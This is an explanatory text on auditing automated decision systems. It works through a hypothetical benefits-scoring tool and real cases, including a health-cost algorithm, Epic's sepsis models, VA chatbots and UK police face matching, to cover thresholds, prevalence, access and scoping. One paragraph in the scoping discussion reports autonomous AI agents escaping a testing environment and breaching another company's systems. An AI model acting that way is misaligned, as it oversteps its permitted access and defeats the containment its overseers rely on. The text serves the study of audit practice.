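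The tool flagged the man with the new job with a score of 0.74. Suppose the auditor runs his stored inputs through version 2.3 and gets 0.61. Either the log did not store the inputs the model received, or something other than version 2.3 produced the score. If version 2.2 gives exactly 0.74, the likely explanation is that an overflow server was still running the older copy on busy days. The comparison did not reveal this because the auditor had read the version from the main server.

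Logs often omit the most important setting. If they leave out the threshold but include the scores, the auditor can usually work it out, because on any day the threshold must lie between the highest score the tool did not flag and the lowest score it did. If these are 0.698 and 0.701 on 3 May but 0.596 and 0.602 on 4 May, someone lowered the threshold overnight. The method needs enough cases near the threshold, and it fails if another rule can also flag applications. The logs must also still exist, and the legal minimum for keeping them can be as short as six months.

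How many decisions to trace depends on how rare a fault the auditor wants to catch. If a discrepancy affects a share *p* of decisions, a random sample of *n* decisions misses it completely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 60 decisions has about a 2% chance of missing a discrepancy that affects 6% of decisions, as the missing-value rule does in this example, and a 55% chance of missing one that affects 1%. Random sampling alone is therefore a poor way to find rare faults. The auditor should add cases from where faults are likely, such as applications with missing records, scores close to the threshold and the busiest days of the year. Some traces should also start from the held payments and run backwards, since a decision that was never logged can't appear in a sample drawn from the log.

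### Configuration audits in aerospace and military software

Engineers did much of this long before anyone audited AI. The US Air Force Electronic Systems Division's *Guide for Technical Reviews and Audits* (1971), written for its contractors, describes two audits that apply to computer programs as well as hardware. In a *functional configuration audit*, the team reviews test data to verify that an item performs as its specification requires. In a *physical configuration audit*, the team compares the item as built with the technical documents that describe it. For software, this means checking program listings, flow charts and manuals.

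Both audits are needed because good test data are of little use if the delivered item differs from the tested one, and an item can match its documents and still not work. To connect the two, the guide requires the functional audit team to also check that the contractor has documented the configuration to which the test data apply. That document is the baseline configuration. After an item passes its physical audit, every later change requires a formal change proposal. If a new contractor builds the same item, its first delivery needs its own physical audit, even though the previous contractor's version passed.

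Under *SWE-084*, NASA still requires managers of its software projects to determine the correct version of each software item and verify that it conforms to the records that define it. According to the accompanying guidance, audits check a sample of records, and auditors should have no direct responsibility for the software they audit. The guidance cites the 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which followed a mix-up between metric and imperial units. The investigators' recommendations included an audit of all data passing between NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and its contractor. A payroll file that switches from monthly to weekly earnings could cause the same kind of fault in the benefits tool.

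Good routine records make these audits easier. According to *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a US military handbook, the more confidence the government has in a contractor's continuous checks of its own configuration, the easier the audit becomes. A city that logs every change to its AI system's settings can expect the same benefit.

The older model of auditing only partly fits AI systems. An aircraft part generally stays as built until someone approves a change, but applicants' circumstances change every month. A configuration audit also checks a system against its specification, so the benefits tool could match its documents in every detail even if more than half of its flags were wrong, as they were in the original test.

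### How AI audits treat the joins between parts

Davis and colleagues examine whether AI auditing has developed anything comparable. They begin with the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They attribute the crashes largely to failures in how the parts of the system worked together, including a control software update that went into service without adequate review and pilots who lacked training in countering the errors. For their review, they searched six databases in November 2024, added 77 documents from their own collection, screened 4,259 in all and included 58.

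All three kinds of join in the review can occur in the benefits tool. The first is between components, as when the city's software turns a payroll record into an input for the model. The second is between a system and its environment, as when a caseworker decides what to do about a flag. The third is between AI systems. If the city used a language model to summarise applicants' letters and fed the summaries into the scoring model, a mistake in a summary could lead to a flag. Audits of joins between AI systems were the least developed. Those that examined general-purpose models usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's product separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other.

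Three of the qualities that the documents assess are specific to these joins. *Compatibility* means that connected parts work together, for example because they run matching software versions. Six of the 58 documents (10.3%) assess it. *Completeness*, which 8.6% assess, means that a process contains everything it needs. For example, a heart-disease model that uses patients' country of origin should be able to place patients from every relevant country. *Oversight*, which 6.9% assess, means that someone has clear authority over a decision and uses it, as when social workers keep or adjust their own risk assessment after seeing an algorithm's score. By comparison, 69% of the documents assess technical performance, usually that of the model.

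These figures are low for documents chosen because they cover more than the model. In the benefits tool, the new missing-value rule is a completeness fault, and an outdated model on the overflow server is a compatibility fault. An audit limited to technical performance could miss both.

Methods are also unsettled, with more than 28 different approaches among the 65.5% of documents that propose a method without applying an existing one. An auditor who wants a procedure with a long record of use will find more in finance and aerospace. However, the review notes that it may under-represent work in industry because it searched mainly academic databases.

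### What each level of access can show

Nearly three-quarters of the audits in the review took an internal approach, and Davis and colleagues suggest this may be because insiders already have access to the data and software. In Vadlamani and colleagues' classification, a company's own teams usually have full access, trusted outside auditors have partial access, and independent researchers can only send inputs and read the outputs. For the benefits tool, these differences would have the following effects.

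| Access | What the auditor can verify | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the tool treats invented applications today, including those with missing records; roughly where the threshold lies | Which component caused a result; what ran last month |
| Documents and logs | Which settings the city recorded, who approved them, and how past cases went | Whether the records are accurate; how the tool would treat cases that have not yet occurred |
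| Full access | The exact model file and code; results of the baseline and live configurations on the same cases; the effect of changing one part at a time | Anything the city has deleted; how staff behave when no auditor is present |

Cen and Alur argue that query access should be the minimum for any audit. Models with the same training data or the same design can behave differently, so only the trained model provides direct evidence of its behavior. Queries also reveal little about trade secrets, and the same test can work on many different systems. They add that query results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

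That guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the live system. A supplier may, without intending to deceive, offer a separate test copy that lacks the live filters or uses a different threshold. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries do not let an auditor study a filter separately from the model behind it, and that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They recommend giving auditors access to the system's internal workings and to information about how the company developed and deployed it, such as code, documentation and internal test results.

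Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured some of these trade-offs. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying the size of each network, the number of queries it could make and the depth of its access to the audited model. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different input.

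So an auditor who wants to compare error rates between groups might reasonably accept less access in exchange for more queries. More queries are a poor substitute for access if the answers may not be honest. Both tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, which limits how much the results show about a live system. The experiments also did not vary access to documents or logs, which probably matters more for the benefits tool than access to the model's internal layers. Queries could not have revealed that the missing-value rule changed without approval.

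*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the leading AI companies, therefore asks for incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs as well as access to the models. Not every member of an audit team needs to see all of this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes tiers that give each person only the access their role requires. General auditors would read policies and governance documents, while technical evaluators would examine model weights and security incidents in a closed environment that they cannot export data from. For the city, a similar split would keep applicants' earnings from anyone who needs only the change records.

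An auditor needs evidence from three parties. The city holds the caseworkers' records and the payment rules, the software company holds the model file and the code that prepares its inputs, and another public office produces the payroll file. An auditor hired by the city has no automatic right to inspect the company's code. The city should obtain that right when it signs its contract with the company, since it will have less bargaining power once its caseworkers depend on the tool.

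### Does a system audit have a natural limit?

Critics object that system audits have no obvious place to stop. The payroll file depends on another office's software, which depends on what employers report. The caseworker's decision depends on training, workload and the manager's targets. A model test has a fixed set of cases and a known price, but an audit of "the whole system" could take years and cost more than a small city could pay.

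The objection is not decisive, because an audit does not have to examine every part equally. Financial auditors face companies with thousands of controls and do not try to examine them all equally. Under the PCAOB's standard, they start with the company's financial statements, identify where a serious misstatement is reasonably possible, and test the controls that address that risk. They need not test a control whose failure could not lead to a serious misstatement, or test two controls that do the same job. They need more evidence when the risk is greater.

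For the benefits tool, the auditor would start with the serious harms, above all a household wrongly losing money. The auditor would then ask how likely each part is to have changed and how many households a fault would affect. The payroll feed affects almost every application and has changed since the test, so it needs close attention. The missing-value rule affects about 600 applications in 10,000 but can push many of them over the threshold, so it also needs a test. A page that shows managers the weekly number of flags affects no one's payment unless managers act on it, so the auditor can leave it out and record why.

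Later audits can require less testing. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, quotes a provision of the same standard that lets an auditor conclude that an automated control still works without repeating the previous year's specific tests. Protiviti considers three years a generally appropriate interval before retesting, or sooner after a significant configuration change. The rule that holds a payment when a caseworker confirms an error is a good candidate for less frequent testing, because the same code will do the same thing next year. The model is a poor candidate even if its checksum stays the same, because its error rates also depend on who applies.

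Risk-based scoping is weak because the auditor has to judge the risks before seeing most of the evidence, and will leave out the overflow server if nobody suspects it. The PCAOB asks auditors to vary their tests from year to year, partly to make them unpredictable. The random part of the tracing sample also helps, because real cases pass through components the auditor assumed were harmless. Both methods can still miss rare faults.

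Limits the auditor chooses also differ from those the audited organisation imposes. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

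The PCAOB's standard for audits of financial controls requires auditors to decline to give an opinion or withdraw if their work is restricted. An auditor of the benefits tool can apply the same principle to a single component. If the software company refuses to show how its code handles missing payroll records, the report should state that the auditor could not examine this part and reached no finding on it. Writing "no problems found" would wrongly imply that the auditor had checked.

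## Checking whether the system is used for what it was tested to do

Staff may use a system's output in ways the test doesn't support, even when the model and settings are the ones tested. The benefits tool's test measured how well its scores pick out errors in new applications for a caseworker to check. The city now also scores yearly renewals, and the fraud team has started to look at the scores. The auditor has to decide how well the original test results apply to each of these uses.

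### The premises between a test and a use

Written out in full, the city's case for relying on its test has six premises:

1. In the test, the tool caught 80% of the faulty applications and left alone 90% of the error-free ones.
2. The live configuration matches the tested one.
3. The test counted as correct what the city now wants to find out.
4. The cases are of the same kinds as in the test, in similar proportions.
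5. The inputs are as complete and accurate as they were in the test.
6. A mistake does no more harm than the city had in mind when it accepted those rates.

If all six premises are true, the city has good grounds for its present use of the tool. Comparing the configurations checks premise 2. Premise 3 is false if the tool is used for a different task, as when the fraud team uses scores for errors to look for dishonesty. Premise 4 is false if the tool is used on a different population, such as renewals, and premise 5 is false if the inputs are worse, as when payroll records are missing.

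Premise 6 no longer holds if the consequence of a flag changes, even though every figure in the test report is still correct. Suppose the 10% false positive rate was accepted when a flag only meant that a caseworker spent 20 minutes on a file, so the 900 false flags in the test would take 300 hours of staff time. If the city starts to hold payments as soon as the tool flags a case, the same 900 false flags leave 900 households without money until someone has checked their files.

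A broken premise removes the evidence for a use without proving that the tool does badly at it.

### Renewals and the effect of prevalence

*Prevalence* is the share of cases that have the feature the tool looks for. In the test, 10% of applications contained an error. Suppose that only 2% of renewals do, because the city corrected most mistakes when these households first applied. The share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) depends on prevalence as well as on the tool's two rates:

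PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With sensitivity still at 80% and specificity at 90%, 10,000 renewals give the following results.

| | New applications in the test | Renewals at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an error | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 800 | 160 |
| False flags | 900 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 14% |
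| Share of all cases handled correctly | 89% | 90% |

A caseworker now has to open seven flagged files to find an error, up from about two. The tool would need a specificity of about 98% to bring the share of correct flags back to 47%. As in the test, overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. It even rises slightly.

The calculation assumes that the two rates carry over to renewals, and they may not. Sensitivity is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose the tool catches 95% of large errors and 50% of small ones, and two-thirds of the errors in the test were large, which gives the 80% in the test report. If only one-third of the errors in renewals are large, sensitivity falls to 65%, and the tool misses 70 of the 200 errors instead of 40.

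Specificity likewise depends on the mix of error-free cases. Shift workers' earnings change from month to month, so the tool finds more mismatches even when they fill in the form correctly. It will wrongly flag more than 10% of the error-free cases if many renewals come from shift workers, and fewer if most come from pensioners with fixed incomes.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A well-known failure of premise 3 comes from US health care. Many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme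 if their scores were above the 97th percentile. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper in a course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An audit that only compared the predictions with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

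But the hospital used the score to represent need. The researchers found that, at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients. The researchers attribute this difference to unequal access to care, so a low cost could mean that a sick patient had gone without treatment.

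To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatic places going to Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% comes from the swapping simulation, although *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different targets, the effect was smaller. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7%, still almost double, when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the original fault well when they write that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want every audit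 to name who chose the objective, which measures stand in for it and why.

The choice of cost had some basis, because the programmes exist partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the programmes mainly prevent medical emergencies and don't reduce costs across the board. The cost test is therefore relevant if a hospital wants to find the patients who will be most expensive, but a hospital that wants to find the sickest patients needs a test against measures of health.

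### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

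In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

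The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's results and the Michigan team's to what each counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. The model's inputs also included antibiotics. A model can score well on a test like Epic's partly by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating, which is of little use to those doctors. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

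The Michigan result may not hold elsewhere either. Other outside tests of the same version gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Even so, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 had the second.

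The new version's results differ greatly between sites. To compare them, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

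A smaller share of flags were correct at MetroHealth than at Oregon, despite MetroHealth's higher specificity, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The benefits tool's flags are less reliable on renewals for the same reason. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

Input quality also mattered. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model could give a usable score, compared with about 10% at Emory. The same model is therefore less useful to a hospital with a slow laboratory. All four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study provides no evidence about hospitals that do not.

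Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits at hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing clinicians the scores. With the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.85 under a definition of sepsis meant for public health surveillance, 0.89 under one common in research and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. Under the research definition, the AUROC was 0.95 for emergency patients whom triage staff had rated less urgent, but 0.74 for those who needed immediate care.

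Performance doesn't always fall this much from one group to another. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared departments within one hospital. Rule-based scores became worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in some departments, while machine-learning models were more stable. An auditor can't tell from a model's type alone whether its results will carry over to a new department.

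### Chatbots that write clinical notes

The tools in the health and sepsis cases each had one task, but staff can give a general-purpose chatbot a new task by typing a new prompt. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, gives its staff two such chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), these chatbots were "not designed specifically for clinical use", but staff were using them to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care.

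The inspectors reviewed a collection of 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other and found that 79 were clinical. Because staff chose which prompts to share, the proportion of all use that was clinical may differ from 59%, and VA had no way to measure it. VA also did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the text they produced.

VA had already classed Ambient AI Scribe, a separate tool for clinical documentation, as "high-impact", which meant human oversight and testing before deployment. It did not class the chatbots this way, although staff used them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed the individual user's responsibility.

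The VA Office of Inspector General identified a risk to patient safety. VA did not label notes that AI had helped write, so it could not readily trace safety problems to the chatbots. The department accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations in full and the third in principle, and promised guidance on clinical use.

An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting team, used off-the-shelf language models to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that the models had flagged more than 2,000 contracts, based on roughly the first 2,500 words of each. The models valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The prompts also did not say which contracts the law required. These problems raised doubts about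 both the task the models were given and the inputs they used. VA replied that its staff review contracts several times before cancelling any, and the engineer said that staff had later corrected the errors.

A pilot in the right setting doesn't guarantee the same results later. The UK's Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum cases. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, found higher error rates in spot checks of live summaries than in the pilot. Subject experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Harder cases or stricter checkers could explain the increase, and an auditor would need to see both sets of checks to find out.

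### Classifying each use

The auditor first takes the system's stated purpose from the provider's instructions, the contract and the test report, and writes it as one sentence that names the task, the cases and the action that follows. For the benefits tool, this might be "selects new applications for a caseworker to check". EU law sets out when a change of purpose creates new legal duties, but the auditor needs to compare the stated purpose with actual use whether or not such duties arise.

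The auditor next lists the system's actual uses. Logs show which types of case the tool has scored and which other programs read the scores. Contracts and data-sharing agreements may reveal that another office receives the scores. Training material shows what staff learn to conclude from a score, and a slide that labels everyone above 0.9 a "high-risk claimant" suggests that the city has begun to judge people instead of forms. In interviews, the auditor should ask staff to open the last case in which they used a score and explain what they did with it, because staff who are asked what the tool is for are likely to repeat the manual. Informal sources help too, as the VA's shared prompts did.

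The auditor then checks each use against the six premises. A use is *covered* if there is evidence for all of them. It is *partly covered* if the test measured the right task but the cases, inputs or consequences differ from those in the test. It is *untested* if the test never measured the task.

| Use | Where the auditor found it | Class | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting new applications that have payroll records | Test report, manual | Covered, if the weekly payroll file gives the same scores as the monthly one | A rerun of the test with weekly files |
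| Selecting renewals | Routing log | Partly covered | A hand-checked sample of past renewals |
| Selecting applications without payroll records | Settings file, logs | Partly covered | A hand-checked sample of these applications |
| Holding payments as soon as the tool flags a case | Payment rules | Partly covered | A count of wrongly held payments, and a decision on how many are acceptable |
| Choosing people for fraud investigation | Training slides, interviews | Untested | Past cases in which investigators established whether the applicant meant to deceive |

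Some of this evidence takes much less work to gather than the rest. Suppose the city runs the tool on 10,000 past renewals and it flags 1,140. By checking a random 300 of the flagged files, caseworkers can estimate the share of correct flags to within about four percentage points. Missed errors are harder to count, because there are only about 40 among the 8,860 unflagged renewals. If caseworkers check 1,000 of those and find five errors, the tool's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The sample of 300 flagged files is enough to show whether flags on renewals waste staff time and trouble honest households, but not to support a claim that the tool catches most errors.

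Until the evidence exists, the city can stop the use or limit its consequences, for example by continuing to pay households during a renewal check. It can also score renewals without showing anyone the scores, as Dutta and colleagues did with the sepsis model, and compare them with what caseworkers find on their own. For the fraud team, even a good test result would not settle whether the city should select people for investigation this way.

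### General-purpose models and intended function

Managers who provide a chatbot can reply that it has no single intended function, so staff can't depart from one. No supplier could test every task a user might think of. The VA leaders' comparison with search engines supports a similar argument, since nobody validates a search engine for each query and users are expected to judge the results. Federal guidance also instructed agencies to reduce unnecessary barriers to AI. If a model does well on many varied tasks, that is probably some reason to expect decent work on a similar new one.

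But a particular deployment has a function even if the model doesn't. When a doctor pastes a patient's record into a chatbot and asks for a note, the chatbot is doing clinical documentation, and VA required testing when a specialised tool did that task. Premises 3 to 6 apply to the chatbot's notes as they do to the scribe's.

A US court used similar reasoning in May 2026, in a case about humanities grants that DOGE had cancelled. DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to help find reasons for cancelling grants and, as CBS News reported, acknowledged that they had not examined the applications. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. According to SDNY Blog, the court answered that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. The case was about whether the cancellations were legal, but the same reasoning applies to an audit, because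 the people who write a prompt for a task give the chatbot its function.

Good average performance is weak evidence that a system works well for a particular use. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers use the same models very differently, so audits that measure performance across all tasks require care. Suppose 95% of a hospital's requests are for routine emails and 5% are for clinical notes. If 1% of the emails and 15% of the notes contain serious errors, the overall rate is 1.7%, which would look reassuring to anyone who didn't know the rate for notes.

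Nobody can test every prompt, but auditors can group prompts by task and by the harm a mistake could do, and ask for tests of the common and the dangerous groups. The organisation also has to decide which uses it allows. Vadlamani and colleagues note that limiting an audit to use "within reason" leaves open what is reasonable, and a written list of permitted uses settles much of that. TechTarget reported that the VA's inspectors recommended that the department define permissible clinical uses for its chatbots. An auditor could then treat any clinical use missing from the list as untested, and require a trial on real patients' records for note-writing but not for rewording a staff email.

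## Auditing thresholds and other decision rules

After an organisation decides which uses of a system to allow, someone still has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which staff act. Changing the threshold can affect as many people as replacing the model, and it often takes a single edit to a settings file.

### One model at two thresholds

Suppose the city lowers the benefits tool's threshold from 0.7 to 0.6. Because the city kept the individual scores from its test, it can recount the results at the new threshold without running the model again.

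| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Missed errors | 200 | 100 |
| False flags | 900 | 1,800 |
| All flags | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 33% |

The lower threshold halves the missed errors and doubles the false flags. It adds 1,000 flags, 100 correct and 900 wrong, so the city gets nine false flags for each extra error it finds. If a flag only leads to a 20-minute check, the city wastes three hours per extra error found, which it might accept. If a flag stops a payment, nine honest households go without money for each extra error found.

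Plotting sensitivity against the *false positive rate* (100% minus specificity) for every possible threshold gives the *receiver operating characteristic* curve. The benefits tool's curve passes through 80% sensitivity at a false positive rate of 10%, and 90% at 20%. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve, while a better model or better inputs can raise the curve. The AUROC figures for the sepsis models measure the area under such a curve. That area reflects every threshold, including many that no hospital would use, so a good AUROC doesn't show how a system performs at the threshold used in deployment.

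Lowering a threshold is worthwhile if

gain in sensitivity × prevalence × cost of a missed error > rise in false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false flag

For new applications, both rates rise by 10 percentage points and prevalence is 10%, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than nine times as bad as a false flag. For renewals, where prevalence is 2%, a missed error must be more than 49 times as bad, even if the tool's two rates are the same as for new applications. A city needs a reason to use one threshold for both kinds of case.

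### Fixed cut-offs, ranked lists and staff capacity

A *fixed cut-off* such as 0.7 treats a given score the same way all year, but the number of flags varies. If the new web form halves the share of faulty applications, the tool flags 1,350 of every 10,000 applications instead of 1,700. A *top-k list* takes the k highest-scoring cases, whatever their scores. A city that always checks the top 1,700 would then also check 350 applications that score below the cut-off, most of them probably error-free.

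With a *capacity-driven cut-off*, the number of flags depends on the number of staff available. If half the caseworkers are on holiday in August, the tool flags half as many applications, and a household with a score of 0.74 may escape a check that it would have faced in March. That is hard to explain to a household with the same score that was checked in March, but ignoring capacity can be worse. Suppose caseworkers can check only 1,700 files and the city lowers its fixed threshold to 0.6. If they take the 2,700 flagged files in order of arrival, they will check about 63% and find about 567 errors, instead of the 800 they would have found at 0.7.

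Top-k and capacity-driven rules make the baseline and live configurations harder to compare, because the effective threshold can change while the setting stays the same. The settings file may read "top 1,700" in both, even though the lowest selected score has fallen from 0.70 to 0.62. The auditor should therefore ask for the lowest selected score in each period, which is the threshold applicants faced.

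Another drawback of a top-k list in a face search is that it returns k faces even if the person in the picture is not in the database. Adding a threshold allows the search to return no faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification".

### Testing face searches in the UK Police National Database

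UK police can compare a picture of an unknown person, called a *probe image*, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database (PND). The probe usually comes from a security camera, a phone or social media. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the matching software reports around 25,000 searches a month. Officially, a match is a lead for officers to check, not evidence.

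The software, from the company Cognitec, went into use in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. The Home Office later commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

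The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which used pictures of 401 volunteers recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer. The *true positive identification rate*, which corresponds to sensitivity, is the share of these searches that returned the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of these searches that returned anyone.

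With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The next table gives the results with a threshold. All columns after the second show false positive identification rates, grouped by the person in the probe image.

| Threshold | Right person returned | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
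| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds another 5.5% of the people who are in the database and adds very few false positives. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 finds another 0.3% but raises the false positive rate by almost 20 percentage points.

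At a threshold of 0.8, about one search in ten for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else, compared with one in 2,500 for a white person. The rate for Black men was one in 250, so a single figure for all Black people hides how high the rate was for Black women. People under 42 also had higher rates than older people.

Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women "at certain settings". This ratio comes from a threshold of 0.8, where the rate for white women was 0.1%. At 0.7, the rate for white women rises to 14.9%, so the ratio falls to about five, but the gap between the two groups grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. An auditor who saw only the ratios might conclude that the lower threshold was fairer.

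The highest threshold, 0.9, also produced unequal results across groups. The software made no false matches, but it found 97.9% of the Asian subjects who were in the database, 91.3% of the white subjects and 86.9% of the Black subjects. A missed match mainly hurts the victim of an unsolved crime, while a false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion.

The probe images also affect who appears in the results. The laboratory calculated whom the software would wrongly rank first at a threshold of 0.7 if the probe images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Black women made up about 1% of arrests but 9% of the wrong top candidates, while white men made up about 69% of arrests and 29% of the wrong top candidates. With no threshold, Black women made up 4% of the wrong top candidates and white men 47%. A threshold therefore makes the relative imbalance worse, even though it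 reduces the number of false matches for every group.

Two features of the test limit how far its rates apply to police work. The pictures were generally good, with faces large and in focus, while many security cameras produce worse ones. The test database was also about a hundredth of the size of the PND, and each additional photograph is another chance of a false match. If every comparison carried the same small, independent risk, a 2.7% false positive rate with 180,000 photographs would become

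1 − (1 − 0.027)^(19,000,000 ÷ 180,000) ≈ 94%

with 19 million. This is probably too high, because some probe images attract far more false matches than others. But an auditor can't simply assume that 2.7% holds for the full database.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey report, citing National Police Chiefs' Council documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

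According to the documents, the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but it also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit".

A serious argument supports the reversal. If trained staff check every candidate, a wrong match may take only a few minutes to rule out, while a missed match may leave a violent offender free. Real probe images are often poor and tend to produce lower scores, so a higher threshold would lose more correct matches in police work than in the laboratory's test. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that wrong matches divert police resources.

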